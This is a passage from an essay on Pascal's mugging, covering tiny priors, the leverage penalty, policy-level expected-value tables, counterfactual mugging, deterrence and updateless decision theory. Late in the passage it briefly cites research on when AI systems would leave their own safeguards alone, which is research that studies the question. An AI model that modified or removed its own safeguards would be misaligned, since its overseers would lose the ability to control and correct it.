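The less probable the rival hypothesis, the lower this minimum. One extremely improbable rival is that you are a "Boltzmann brain". Physicists sometimes discuss these brains, which form by chance out of drifting particles, complete with false memories. You might give this hypothesis a probability of only 1 in 10^(10⁷⁰). If the adventure contains a trillion bits of experience, the probability that such a brain would have exactly those experiences by chance is about 1 in 10^(3 × 10¹¹). Multiplying the two probabilities leaves the larger exponent almost unchanged,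 so your prior for H must be at least about 1 in 10^(10⁷⁰). With a googolplex of lives at stake, the expected number of lives saved still has very nearly a googol digits.

The argument already applies before you have seen anything. It leaves you with two options that few people want. You can say that after days of adventures you would still think it more likely that you were a stray brain in space, or you can pay the next stranger who makes the offer.

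But even if the portal convinced Anna that the mugger has astonishing powers, she could still refuse to believe the number. If she counted one person per second for eighty years, she would get to about 2.5 billion. Everything she saw on the adventure could look the same if he could save only 10³⁰ people and was exaggerating, so she would have little but his word for the googolplex. The argument sets a minimum for her probability that such a being exists. It sets a minimum for the googolplex only if, after days of finding him truthful about everything else, she would give that claim even a one-in-a-million chance of being true. I suspect most people would give it at least that, and Anna has to say they would be wrong.

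The dark-energy equations are harder for her because the number follows from simple laws that fit the data. She could add a rule that the laws stop working before anyone can create that many people, but nothing in the data suggests one. Her only reason for adding it would be that she had already ruled out the number.

### Can you revise the prior instead?

Yudkowsky gives another answer in the version of the dialogue closest to his own reaction. He refuses to pay, but when he sees the sky open, he says that he will have to rethink a lot of things and hands over the five dollars. He and the mugger turn out to have only imagined this. The mugger points out that if this evidence would have convinced him, his prior must already be high enough to make paying worthwhile. Yudkowsky still refuses. He admits that this is incoherent but thinks it is acceptable for someone with limited computing power.

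Yudkowsky compares this to mathematics. You might give a theorem a probability of 50% because you can't tell whether it follows from your axioms. Someone then shows you an intermediate result that makes the theorem look obvious, and you go up to 91%. You have learned something about what your own assumptions imply, but nothing about the world. Likewise, if the sky opened, Yudkowsky would conclude that he had made a mistake in working out the prior. Someone with well-judged priors should almost never see evidence of ten billion to one for a claim they had singled out in advance and put at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a mistake is the better explanation when it happens.

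Mistakes of this sort are common enough to matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability assuming that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

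Pascal can allow for the chance that his own reasoning is wrong. Suppose it gives the mugger a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the mugger's probability is one in a billion. Pascal's overall prior is then about 10⁻¹², and evidence of ten billion to one would raise it to about 1%. This resembles Yudkowsky's change of mind, but it is ordinary conditionalisation, because Pascal's prior was never 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the mugger offers a googolplex of lives, a prior of 10⁻¹² is already high enough to justify paying on expected value, even if the sky never opens.

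Yudkowsky replies that you can't raise the probability of every improbable claim to allow for your own mistakes. He agrees that nobody could make 3↑↑↑3 separate statements and expect to be wrong only about once. But a mugger could tell so many incompatible stories that if you raised the probability of each, the total would exceed 1. Finding a flaw in your reasoning wouldn't tell you which story to believe. This is a good reason to make P(X | not A) very small for most stories, but it doesn't show that the probability should be as small as one in a googolplex for a story as simple to state as this one.

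### Is that still updating?

Evidence e can multiply a probability by at most 1/P(e). If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a billion that he will see the sky open, then seeing it can raise a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to at most 10⁻⁹¹. If he ends up at 1%, he hasn't conditionalised on what he saw, so either he has replaced his prior or his prior was never 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

If Pascal replaces conditionalization, he can no longer rely on Brown's argument that no other way of updating does better, as judged by his prior. The reply also works only if his present probability for the mugger's story, given that the sky opens, is lower than the probability he would have if it did open. He must therefore either expect to change his mind in a way he now considers mistaken or admit that his present conditional probability is wrong.

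In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, by contrast, Pascal revises a probability downward to protect his wallet. He puts the probability of the mugger delivering x days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), which falls fast enough that no promise is worth his wallet. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for 2ˣ others to silently promise x days each. Pascal divides his estimate by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is so outlandish, but the expected total still has no limit. He then switches to a formula with 2ˣ in the denominator, and the mugger complains that Pascal's only reason is to keep his wallet.

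Whether the complaint is fair depends on what Pascal meant his first formula to cover. If he meant the total number of days he might receive from anyone, the formula already gives the Boss's offer of x × 2ˣ days a low enough probability, and he is only working out what he had already said. If he meant the days he might receive from one mugger acting alone, he has had to come up with a probability for a situation he hadn't considered.

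Real people almost never have a prior for a claim like the mugger's. Nobody has assigned a probability to every possible state of affairs, and someone who says "one in a googolplex" in an alley is probably making it up on the spot. On this view, you can't have violated a prior you never had, and the hole in the sky gives you a reason to think about the question properly for the first time. That is a fair description of people, but if Pascal has no probability for the claim, he can't calculate the expected utility of paying or of refusing, which weakens everyone else's argument as well as the mugger's. The view also doesn't help anyone who has to write a prior down, which is why Yudkowsky, who was thinking about how to build an AI, didn't settle for it.

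You could also give up the tiny prior and still refuse to pay until the man makes the sky open. Before that, a policy of paying would let anyone get five dollars from you by making up a story. Afterwards, a lie makes much less sense, since a man who could put on such a display would have easier ways to get five dollars. You may well be dreaming, but in that case you lose no real money by paying. This explains the change in behaviour better than a tiny prior does. But the losses from rewarding liars are of an ordinary size, so a googolplex of lives outweighs them too if you give the original claim a probability anywhere above one in a googolplex. To refuse at the start, you need either the tiny prior or some rule other than maximising expected utility on your current probabilities.

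### Living with a dogmatic prior

The remaining option is to keep the tiny prior and accept that you would never believe the mugger's number. The EA Forum's defence of dogmatic priors compared them to Occam's razor, as an assumption we need to make sensible decisions. But Occam's razor lets enough evidence persuade you of almost anything you could check, while a prior with a steep enough tail would keep you from ever accepting some conclusions, even if you saw the hole in the sky.

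A prior too low for any evidence to overcome may be less unreasonable in the mugger's case than it looks. If the mugger is telling the truth, at least a googolplex of people exist. Even if only one person in 10^(10²⁶) had your exact experiences by accident, an unimaginable number of people would wrongly think they were about to save a googolplex of lives. A prior that kept everyone with those experiences from believing the mugger's number would therefore lead nearly all of them to the correct conclusion.

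Such a low prior is harder to defend in the physics institute example, where you would have to reject a theory that explains the data because of what our descendants might do with it. Yudkowsky thinks some penalty on enormous stakes is needed, because otherwise expected utilities don't converge, but he also wants to be ready to reconsider the prior when strong evidence appears. He says that how to reconsider it is underspecified and that the whole problem is unsolved.

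The combination also puts planning and acting in conflict. Suppose Pascal plans at home with a prior like Anna's. His best plan is to refuse to pay for a googolplex of lives even if the sky opens, because on that prior nothing he sees could make paying worthwhile. If the sky does open and he revises his prior, he will want to pay. He can foresee this at home, so he has to decide whether to bind himself to the plan or leave room in it for a later judgement that is wrong by his present probabilities.

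## Does it matter that others in your position follow the same policy?

So far Pascal has rated his policies by their effect on his own money. But a mugger who threatens 3↑↑↑3 lives is describing a world with at least 3↑↑↑3 people, and in a world that size a great many people will hear the same story from liars. If they all reason as Pascal does, his policy also determines what happens to their money. Counting these people can change which policy is best, and on some assumptions the number of lives the mugger names no longer affects the result.

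### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the leverage penalty, under which your prior probability of being the one on whom N others depend should fall as 1/N, because few people can be in that position.

Imagine a town of a million people where nobody's fate depends on more than one person. At most ten people can each control the fate of 100,000 others, so someone picked at random has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them. A city of a billion could have up to 10,000 such people, but the chance is still at most 1 in 100,000.

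In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky relaxes the condition by letting up to ten people share responsibility for an outcome and up to ten separate occasions shape each person's fate. The chance that a random person has this kind of power over N others is then at most 100/N, and the factor of 100 makes no practical difference when N is a googolplex.

Suppose there are eight chances in a billion that aliens will land next year and make some human the ruler of Earth. There are about eight billion candidates, so your own chance of being chosen is 10⁻¹⁸. In everyday cases, nobody would call dividing by the number of candidates a penalty. The mugger's story works the same way, except that believing it also means believing that a vast number of extra candidates exist.

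Under the penalty, you can think you are special only if your experiences are at least as rare as the position you think you occupy. In Yudkowsky's example, 10⁸⁰ future lives depend on 10¹¹ humans. These humans meet the requirement if nobody else has experiences like theirs, and each then influences 10⁶⁹ lives on average. If 10²⁰ simulated people share your experiences for every real person who has them, your average influence drops to 10⁴⁹ lives, which is still enormous.

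The penalty gives you a prior like Ben's, so you weigh a threat in proportion to the strength of the evidence for it, whatever N is. That is why the person in Yudkowsky's example paid after the sky opened.

But dividing by N alone isn't enough. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives the mugger's offer a probability of 1/N, so that five dollars saves one life on average. That person then asks to save N/500 lives for a penny instead. This has a probability of 500/N, so the penny also saves one life on average. The person's expected total is infinite, as Ben's was. Yudkowsky therefore adds a complexity penalty. Each possible world then adds at most a constant times its complexity weight, and since those weights sum to at most one, the total is finite.

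He was uneasy about paying someone you firmly believe to be lying, and he was also still unsure of the proposal itself. He called it weak even by his own standards and worried that it might have crazy implications for what you should infer from your own existence.

### Getting the same answer from a policy

You can reach the same result without penalising any hypothesis, by asking which policy is best for everyone who might be in your position.

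Suppose every possible world has N people. With prior probability q, exactly one of them meets a mugger who really will kill the others unless he gets five dollars. In the remaining worlds, nobody faces a genuine threat, but a share f of the people meet an impostor who offers the same evidence. Each payment means c fewer lives saved elsewhere. Everyone who sees this evidence follows the same policy.

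A policy of paying saves q × N lives in expectation. It also hands money to f × N impostors in the worlds without a genuine threat. So paying is better when

q × N > (1 − q) × f × N × c

N appears on both sides and cancels. Since q is tiny, 1 − q is practically one, and the condition becomes q/f > c.

The person facing the genuine mugger is certain to see the evidence, and anyone else sees it with probability f, so the likelihood ratio is 1/f. The leverage penalty leads to the same condition. It gives you a prior of q/N of being the one person who matters, and the evidence multiplies this by 1/f. Multiplying by the N lives at stake then gives an expected value of q/f lives.

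Let q be 10⁻²⁰ and c be 10⁻³, so that five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life.

| Share who meet an impostor (f) | People (N) | Expected lives saved by paying | Expected cost of paying, in lives | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ | Refuse |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁸⁸ | Refuse |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | Pay |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁷⁹ | Pay |

The answer changes at f = 10⁻¹⁷, whatever N is. Evidence of a billion to one is too weak here, although it was enough for the person in Yudkowsky's example, who set his prior at 1/N and so in effect assumed that q is about one. If you also think that worlds with genuine muggers are rare, you need stronger evidence before you pay.

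You may never get enough evidence to justify complying, because f includes everyone who hallucinates the whole scene. If one person in a billion does, the best policy with q at 10⁻²⁰ is to refuse even if you see the sky open.

The calculation assumes that a genuine mugger always shows this evidence, that impostors turn up equally often whether or not people pay them, and that saving twice as many lives is twice as good. It also ignores the five dollars the genuine mugger takes.

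The assumption that all worlds are the same size is partly harmless. If only one world in a trillion has N people, that factor applies to both sides and cancels too. Then q is the share of N-person worlds that have a genuine mugger, and smaller worlds contain too few people to matter. But some N-person worlds must contain only impostors. If every world with N people had a genuine mugger, the impostors in other worlds would have few victims, and the mugger could win by naming a bigger number.

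### Would you bet on what the mugger tells you?

A critic of the leverage penalty argues that nobody really believes the probabilities it assigns. Suppose the sky opens and the mugger adds that, if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, a long shot will win tomorrow's horse race. Under the leverage penalty, the probability that he is telling the truth is still about a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3, so the tip is worthless. Yet most people would take some interest in the odds on that horse.

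They might be interested for another reason, since someone who can open the sky may well know about horses even if he is lying about the lives. But if the tip depends entirely on the claim about the lives, the policy calculation comes out against betting. In the genuine world one person wins the bet, and in the other worlds f × N people lose their stakes. The winnings don't grow with N, so they don't make up for the losses.

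If f is 10⁻¹⁸, you should give the mugger five dollars but refuse to bet five dollars on his horse. These choices are consistent, because the gift might save everybody while the bet could only make one person richer. They are also odd, and people who find them unacceptable have a reason to doubt that enormous stakes should count in full.

### The people watching

Suppose several people overhear the mugger. They have no power over the 3↑↑↑3 lives, so the leverage penalty seems not to apply to them. If they can give his story a much higher probability than you can, they should be urging you to pay. But anyone who stepped forward to pay on your behalf would gain the same power over those lives, so the penalty would then apply to them and they would disbelieve the story as you do.

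A lottery example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose a planet of 10¹⁵ people holds a lottery with one winner, and an official visits the winner to check her identity card. Pranksters dressed as officials also visit one person in a million to steal their cards, so there are a billion fake visits and one real one. Anyone who gets a visit should think the visitor is a prankster. Neighbours watching from across the road should be just as confident of this, even though they could not have won anything by opening the door, because living opposite the winner is as unlikely as being the winner, give or take the number of neighbours.

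The same is true on the mugger's street. If N is 10³⁰, q is 10⁻²⁰ and f is 10⁻⁹, a bystander can assign a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a genuine mugger existing somewhere. But impostors have about 10²¹ victims in each of the other worlds, so the probability that this mugger is the genuine one is about 10⁻⁴¹ for both you and the bystander. Bystanders should therefore want you to follow the policy you would choose yourself.

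### When many people have leverage

Hanson's reasoning relies on leverage being rare, and a commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* describes a world where it isn't. A Lord of the Matrix runs simulations of human civilisation one after another. In each, he picks a few people and offers each of them, for five dollars, to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets this offer, so getting it isn't very surprising.

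If there are N simulations, about N people, or a few times that, hear the offer, and each refusal puts a speck in each of up to N later simulations. The total number of specks therefore seems to grow as N². The amount impostors collect grows only as N, so paying appears to be the better policy when N is large enough.

But a simulation of ten billion people can't hold a googolplex of specks. After enough refusals, everyone's eyes hold as much dust as they can, and another refusal makes nothing worse. If there is a limit to how badly each simulation can go, the harm from a policy of refusing also grows only in proportion to N, and N cancels again. So leverage can be common without changing the result, as long as there is a limit to what one person can gain or lose.

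### Stakes that aren't numbers of people

Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days of his own instead of threatening anyone, and a larger offer doesn't imply that more people exist. The same goes for a threat to lock you in a spaceship for 3↑↑↑3 years, or an offer of one moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as a normal one.

Let U be the number of happy days the mugger offers, and suppose that every world has 10¹⁰ people. If f is 10⁻⁹, impostors approach ten of them, so a policy of paying costs ten wallets, each worth a day. If q is 10⁻²⁰, an offer of 10¹⁸ days has an expected value of 0.01 days, which is less than the ten days lost, so Pascal should refuse. An offer of 10²² days has an expected value of 100 days, so he should pay. U doesn't cancel out of the comparison, so the mugger can win by raising his offer.

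Yudkowsky suggests counting points in a network of causes and effects instead of people. A very long life contains very many moments, and few of them can determine what happens in all the others. This might resolve the spaceship example, but it doesn't resolve the example of a single moment of intense pleasure unless greater intensity requires a proportionally larger brain.

Counting also fails if the victims couldn't be in your position. Suppose the mugger threatens N pigs in a factory farm. Impostors don't ask pigs for money, so the number of people who pay doesn't rise with N. Or suppose that all N potential victims see a coloured mark in the corner of their vision, and you don't. You can then be sure that you aren't one of them, because the absence of a mark is overwhelming evidence of the kind that a human brain supposedly can't receive.

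You could try to restore the balance by considering other possible worlds. If a world with N pigs is possible, so is a world with N people in ordinary streets, a share f of whom meet impostors. Their total losses would again be proportional to N. In such a world, even choosing lunch has enormous stakes, since everyone who reasons as you do makes the same choice. But the mugger's story doesn't include these people, so you have to decide to weigh his world against theirs and not against some other, larger world.

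### Worlds with more copies of you

The most serious difficulty is choosing which worlds to compare. The critic who raised the problem of the bet began with a world containing 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A Matrix Lord approaches one copy, offers no evidence, and kills all the others if that copy refuses to pay. No other copy experiences anything similar. The offer to one copy is part of the hypothesis, so the hypothesis needn't have a probability as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and a policy of paying seems to save an unimaginable number of lives.

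Readers replied that you should also consider worlds with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you and no Matrix Lords, where ordinary liars approach people as often as they do here. Those worlds are far more probable, and a policy of paying would cost some of the copies in them five dollars each. This is the same calculation as the one with f and q, and the critic accepted it.

He then pointed out that you should also consider larger worlds with (3↑↑↑3)² copies of you, in which 3↑↑↑3 copies face genuine Matrix Lords, each with power over 3↑↑↑3 others, and nobody meets an impostor. The lives at stake there outweigh all the money lost in the smaller worlds. But a world with (3↑↑↑3)² copies could also contain only impostors, which favours refusing. A world with (3↑↑↑3)³ copies could contain (3↑↑↑3)² genuine threats, which favours paying.

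The pattern is easier to see with smaller numbers. Suppose the world has a one in a thousand chance of having 10³⁰ people, one in a million of having 10⁶⁰, one in a billion of having 10⁹⁰, and so on. At every size, one world in 10²⁰ has genuine muggers who together threaten almost everyone. The others have only impostors, with f = 10⁻⁹ and c = 10⁻³.

| People in the world | Expected lives saved by paying | Expected cost of paying, in lives |
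|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁶⁰ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴² |
| 10⁹⁰ | 10⁶¹ | 10⁶⁹ |

Within each row, refusing is better by a factor of 100 million. But if you compare the cost in each row with the lives saved in the row below, paying is better every time, by an even larger factor. If there were a largest possible world, the last row would make refusing better overall. Without one, both columns have infinite totals, so the prior doesn't rank the two policies. N still cancels between worlds of the same size, but you can no longer use that to decide what to do.

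Asking how probable it is that your own mugger is honest doesn't get you any further. Suppose a fair coin decides whether one person or two people exist, and everyone can bet that there are two. If each person risks $2 to win $1, the group is equally likely to win $2 or lose $2, so the bet is fair. Judging the bet by everyone's total winnings is therefore equivalent to treating the two-person world as twice as probable. Philosophers call weighting worlds by how many people in them share your evidence the self-indication assumption. Under this assumption, the probability that your mugger is honest is the expected number of people who meet honest muggers divided by the expected number who meet any mugger, and both numbers are infinite.

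The rival self-sampling assumption treats you as a random pick from the people in whichever world is real. Like the leverage penalty, it can give the mugger's claim a probability of about 1 in 3↑↑↑3. But it also gives even odds on the coin, so people who followed it would turn down bets that the group as a whole should want them to take.

The totals are finite only if, as worlds get larger, their probability falls faster than their population grows. Hanson's point about who can depend on whom doesn't require this, because it concerns your place within a world, not the world's size. Yudkowsky's combination of penalties meets the condition by dividing each world's weight among its inhabitants. He pictures a multiverse where each world has a fixed amount of reality, larger for simpler worlds, which its inhabitants split. He gives this reality a deliberately silly name, "magical reality fluid",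 to mark his confusion about it. He doesn't claim that we live in such a multiverse, but uses the picture to show that the two penalties can be true together.

On this view, a mugger can't threaten more than the whole supply of reality. If you think your share is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, he can control at most 10¹⁰⁰ times that share. To believe he controls 3↑↑↑3 times as much as you, you would have to conclude that your share and the importance of your life are vastly smaller than you thought. But we have no strong evidence that reality comes in amounts. If the shares only describe how much you care about different people, you need a reason to care less about people just because they live in a crowded world.

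### Do lives add up?

All these calculations treat N lives as N times as important as one. The critic calls this the linear utility hypothesis. It holds that how much a person's experience matters doesn't depend on what else exists in the universe, so if a planet of people is worth one unit, N copies of it are worth N units.

He thinks few people's preferences fit it. For example, he expects almost everyone to choose a guaranteed future of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people over a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² happy people and a 90% chance that humanity dies out now, even though the gamble has ten times the expected number of happy people. Counting extinction as a further, fixed loss doesn't solve the problem, because large enough populations outweigh it. Similarly, someone who just added up the value of each year would be happy to live their best year over and over, with their memory wiped each time,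 but most people would prefer an ordinary life of the same length.

One argument for the hypothesis is that it seems strange for events in a distant galaxy to change how much it matters to save somebody here. A second, mathematical argument is that if your influence is a tiny part of everything you care about, and utility changes smoothly, then twice the effect is worth about twice as much. That is a good reason to value saving 20,000 birds ten times as much as saving 2,000. The mathematical argument doesn't apply to a mugger who threatens nearly everyone in existence, because he threatens a large part of what you care about.

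A Matrix Lord's threat against 3↑↑↑3 people can be less serious if exact duplicates add no moral value. A brain with 10¹⁰ neurons has far fewer than 3↑↑↑3 possible states, so most of those people would have to be duplicates unless their minds were incomprehensibly large. On this view, a Matrix Lord who kills every copy of you but one has done no harm.

But N may then stop cancelling, and the change can favour the mugger. Suppose the value of a population is the natural logarithm of its size. A genuine mugger who kills everyone but you destroys ln N units of value. The impostors take the equivalent of a fraction f × c of the population, which lowers the logarithm by about f × c however many people there are. Paying is now better when

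q × ln N > f × c

With q at 10⁻²⁰, f at 10⁻⁹ and c at 10⁻³, this happens once N has more than about 43 million digits. A googolplex has about a googol digits. So on the same evidence, you should refuse to pay to save 10¹⁰⁰ people but agree to pay to save a googolplex, even though this utility function values large populations less than the linear one did.

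## Should the response be fixed in advance and never revised?

If nobody reacts to Pascal's policy, he gains nothing by fixing his response in advance, because he would choose the same acts when the time came. But if other people can predict what he will do, his policy affects which situations he gets into and what happens to him in situations where he has no choice to make. The policy that looks best on his prior can then include an act that looks bad on his posterior.

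### Paying for a toss you have already lost

The standard case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, who never lies and predicts people perfectly, tells you that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails. He asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never see him again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

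Now that the coin has landed, paying just costs you $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails had an expected gain of

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract to pay $1,000 if you refused. But you hear about the game only after the toss, when it is too late to bind yourself.

In the earlier algebra, the act you chose for each observation appeared in only one term of the sum. Here, what you do on tails also determines what you receive on heads, so it appears in both terms. Someone who conditionalises on tails drops the heads term and refuses to pay. The payer and the refuser agree that the coin landed tails but disagree about whether money you would have received on heads should still count.

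One of Nesov's commenters gives a more familiar version. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one will win $10,000. You are out when the seller comes round, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Most people would probably repay him. But other commenters point out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and it isn't clear that Bob would have withheld the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him.

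A symmetric version gives a better argument for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. Someone whose policy is to pay always ends up $9,900 ahead, and someone who always refuses gets nothing, so you can see which policy is better without averaging over the two sides. But someone who sees heads and treats their behaviour on tails as already settled will still refuse, since paying the $100 doesn't seem to get them anything. In Nesov's original version, the payer is worse off on tails, so the symmetric case doesn't settle whether to pay there.

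Doing well may not show that you chose rationally, either. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a sceptical review of a closely related theory, discusses a problem with two transparent boxes, one of which holds $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the other only if he expected you to leave the $1,000. The reviewer thinks you should take both boxes, because that is certain to get you $1,000 more than taking one. Almost everyone who takes one box becomes a millionaire, but on this view that is because the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

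*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* still recommends paying, but for a different reason: paying is something like cooperating with your past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. That makes paying seem less absurd, though it is hard to see why you should cooperate with a past self who had never heard of Omega and had no plan for meeting him.

### Which threats does refusing deter?

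Suppose two kinds of people might threaten to do $10,000 of damage to your shop unless you pay them $100. Both kinds will carry out the threat if you refuse. A calculating threatener predicts your policy and approaches you only if you would pay, while an indiscriminate one approaches you regardless. This year, the chance that a calculating threatener takes an interest in your shop is 1 in 10, and the chance that an indiscriminate one does is 1 in 10,000.

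| Policy | Expected loss to calculating threateners | Expected loss to indiscriminate threateners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.1 × $100 = $10 | 0.0001 × $100 = $0.01 | $10.01 |
| Refuse | $0 | 0.0001 × $10,000 = $1 | $1 |

Refusing to pay deters only the calculating threateners, who make threats when they expect to be paid. The indiscriminate ones make threats anyway, and refusing them loses you $10,000 when paying would lose you $100. But they are so rare that refusing is still the better policy. Someone who waits until a threat arrives to decide will compare the two losses and pay, and the calculating threateners will know this and threaten them.

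A policy of always refusing is uncomfortable to follow when it fails. If somebody threatens you anyway, you can be sure that he is indiscriminate. You then lose $10,000 instead of $100 to deter people other than the one threatening you.

*Open-minded updatelessness* uses the game of Chicken to describe the same situation. Alice and a predictor drive straight at each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The predictor chooses first, but he foresees how Alice will respond. If her policy is to drive on whatever he does, a normal predictor swerves, but a "crazy" one drives on anyway. If crazy predictors are improbable enough on Alice's prior, her best policy is to drive on every time. In the rare case where the predictor doesn't swerve, she knows he is crazy, but her policy still makes her crash.

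Whether deterrence justifies refusing depends on how large the threatened loss is compared with the demand. In the shop example, refusing is better as long as indiscriminate threateners make up less than 1% of the people who would come to you if you paid, because $100 is 1% of $10,000. If a mugger threatens to take away 10¹⁸ happy days unless you hand over a wallet worth one happy day, you would have to be confident that fewer than one in 10¹⁸ of the people who make such threats, liars included, are both able to carry them out and indifferent to your policy. Nobody could have grounds for the confidence needed when the threat is to 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

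The case for refusing also depends on the threateners predicting well. If calculating threateners mistook one refuser in a hundred for a payer, refusing would cost another 0.1 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $10, for a total of $11, and paying would become slightly better. With higher stakes, even rarer mistakes would make paying better.

So deterrence is a good reason to refuse ordinary extortion, a poor reason to refuse Pascal's mugger, and no reason to refuse an offer like the one in Bostrom's dialogue. If a real magician approaches only people who would accept, a policy of refusing keeps him away too, and you lose the happy days he would have given you.

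### How an updateless agent uses evidence

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a rule, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT), that makes you pay Omega without any contract. It treats you as a decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all your memories and observations and has to return an output Y. The possible worlds are programs, some of which run S. For each possible Y, you work out how all these programs would turn out if S returned Y on input X, and you choose the Y with the highest expected utility. You use the probabilities you began with, even for worlds that X rules out.

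With Omega, there are two programs. In one, the coin has landed on the losing side, and the program takes $100 from you if S pays. The other gives you $10,000 if it predicts that S would have paid on the losing side. If you start with $100, paying leaves you with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves you with $100 in both programs.

An updateless agent still takes account of what it sees. Wei Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The agent has to state the probability that the next ball drawn will be red, and scores more for accurate answers. The best policy is to say 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two, and zero once all five red balls are out, which are the same probabilities that conditionalising gives. What the agent says after two red balls affects its score only in worlds where the first two balls were red,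 so it can ignore other worlds when choosing that answer. The agent departs from conditionalisation only when its act also affects other worlds.

The original rule has a flaw, because it chooses one output at a time. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe an agent who presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of having done so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for mixing them. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, and it can end up with $5. Wei Dai's later version avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

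EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability that history E happens if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the best f before looking at any input. After that, it only has to look up what f says to do.

One argument for being an updateless agent is that you never want to restrict your own future choices. Before the toss, someone who conditionalises would gladly sign a contract that makes them pay Omega, while an updateless agent would pay without one. Demski and colleagues, who want to know when AI systems would leave their own safeguards alone, prove that an agent who chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it, and the second is just as good if only behaviour affects the payoff. They don't find this result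 very satisfying, because choosing a whole policy in one enormous calculation is unrealistic. The theorem shows only that the agent is content with the policy when judging it by its own prior, not that the policy is a good one.

### Worlds that keep their weight

If you never set a world's probability to zero, worlds that you know aren't real can keep influencing what you do. Nesov's readers came up with a simple case in which No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega, and asks for nothing. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so you should pay only if p is below about a third. If p was a half and Omega turns up, you know that No-mega isn't coming, but your best policy on the prior is still to refuse Omega because of what No-mega would have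 given you.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* generalizes the problem with Lizard World. Suppose your prior gave you an even chance of ending up on Earth or in a world ruled by lizards, who greatly reward anyone whose policy is to behave like an updating agent. You find yourself on Earth. If the lizards' reward is big enough, you will refuse Omega for the rest of your life. Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it lives in, and a broad prior will include many worlds like Lizard World.

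Even tiny probabilities can have this effect. At home, Pascal calculated that planning to pay a mugger who offered 10¹⁸ happy days was worth 0.000099 days. Suppose he also gave a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a world where lizards grant 10¹⁶ happy days to anyone whose policy is to refuse such offers. Planning to refuse is then worth 0.0001 days, slightly more than planning to pay, so the best policy is to refuse. An updateless Pascal still refuses in the alley because of the lizards, even though he can see that he isn't in their world. If he conditionalised on what he saw, he would ignore the lizards and expect to gain 99 days by paying.

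The lizards' offer has to be worth only a ten-thousandth of a day to change Pascal's response, because he had just one chance in a million of hearing the mugger's offer. The more unusual his situation, the more easily rewards in a remote world can change how he responds to it. This time the lizards save his wallet, but they could just as well reward people who pay, and an updateless Pascal could then lose his wallet because of creatures he is certain don't exist.

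A reader of Demski's essay objected that agents who update have the same trouble. A god who never intervenes might reward you in heaven for never eating an apple, and someone who thought this probable enough would never eat one. Demski replied that updateless agents have this problem in addition to the lizards. Someone who updates can lower the probability of a heaven or hell when evidence counts against it, but evidence can't reduce the weight that an updateless agent gives to Lizard World. Favouring simple hypotheses may not help either, since a description of lizards who reward the same behaviour in many worlds doesn't have to single out Earth.

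The reply is right about the lizards but overstates how much updating helps. Updating protects you only from hypotheses that conflict with your evidence. If there were a god who never intervened, you would see exactly what you would see if there were no god, so no observation makes such a god less probable. De Blanc's theorem relied on hypotheses of this kind.

Another reader pointed out that lizards matter only if they outweigh the anti-lizards who punish whatever the lizards reward. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often the problem would arise, but he doubted that everything would cancel out. That would require the two sides to balance almost exactly, as with Hiller and Hasan's many muggers.

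You could also give Lizard World a very low prior. If the prior has a thin enough tail, all such worlds together may be worth less than the wallet. But an updateless agent has to choose the right prior before it has any evidence, because no later evidence can correct a mistake.

### The same coin every week

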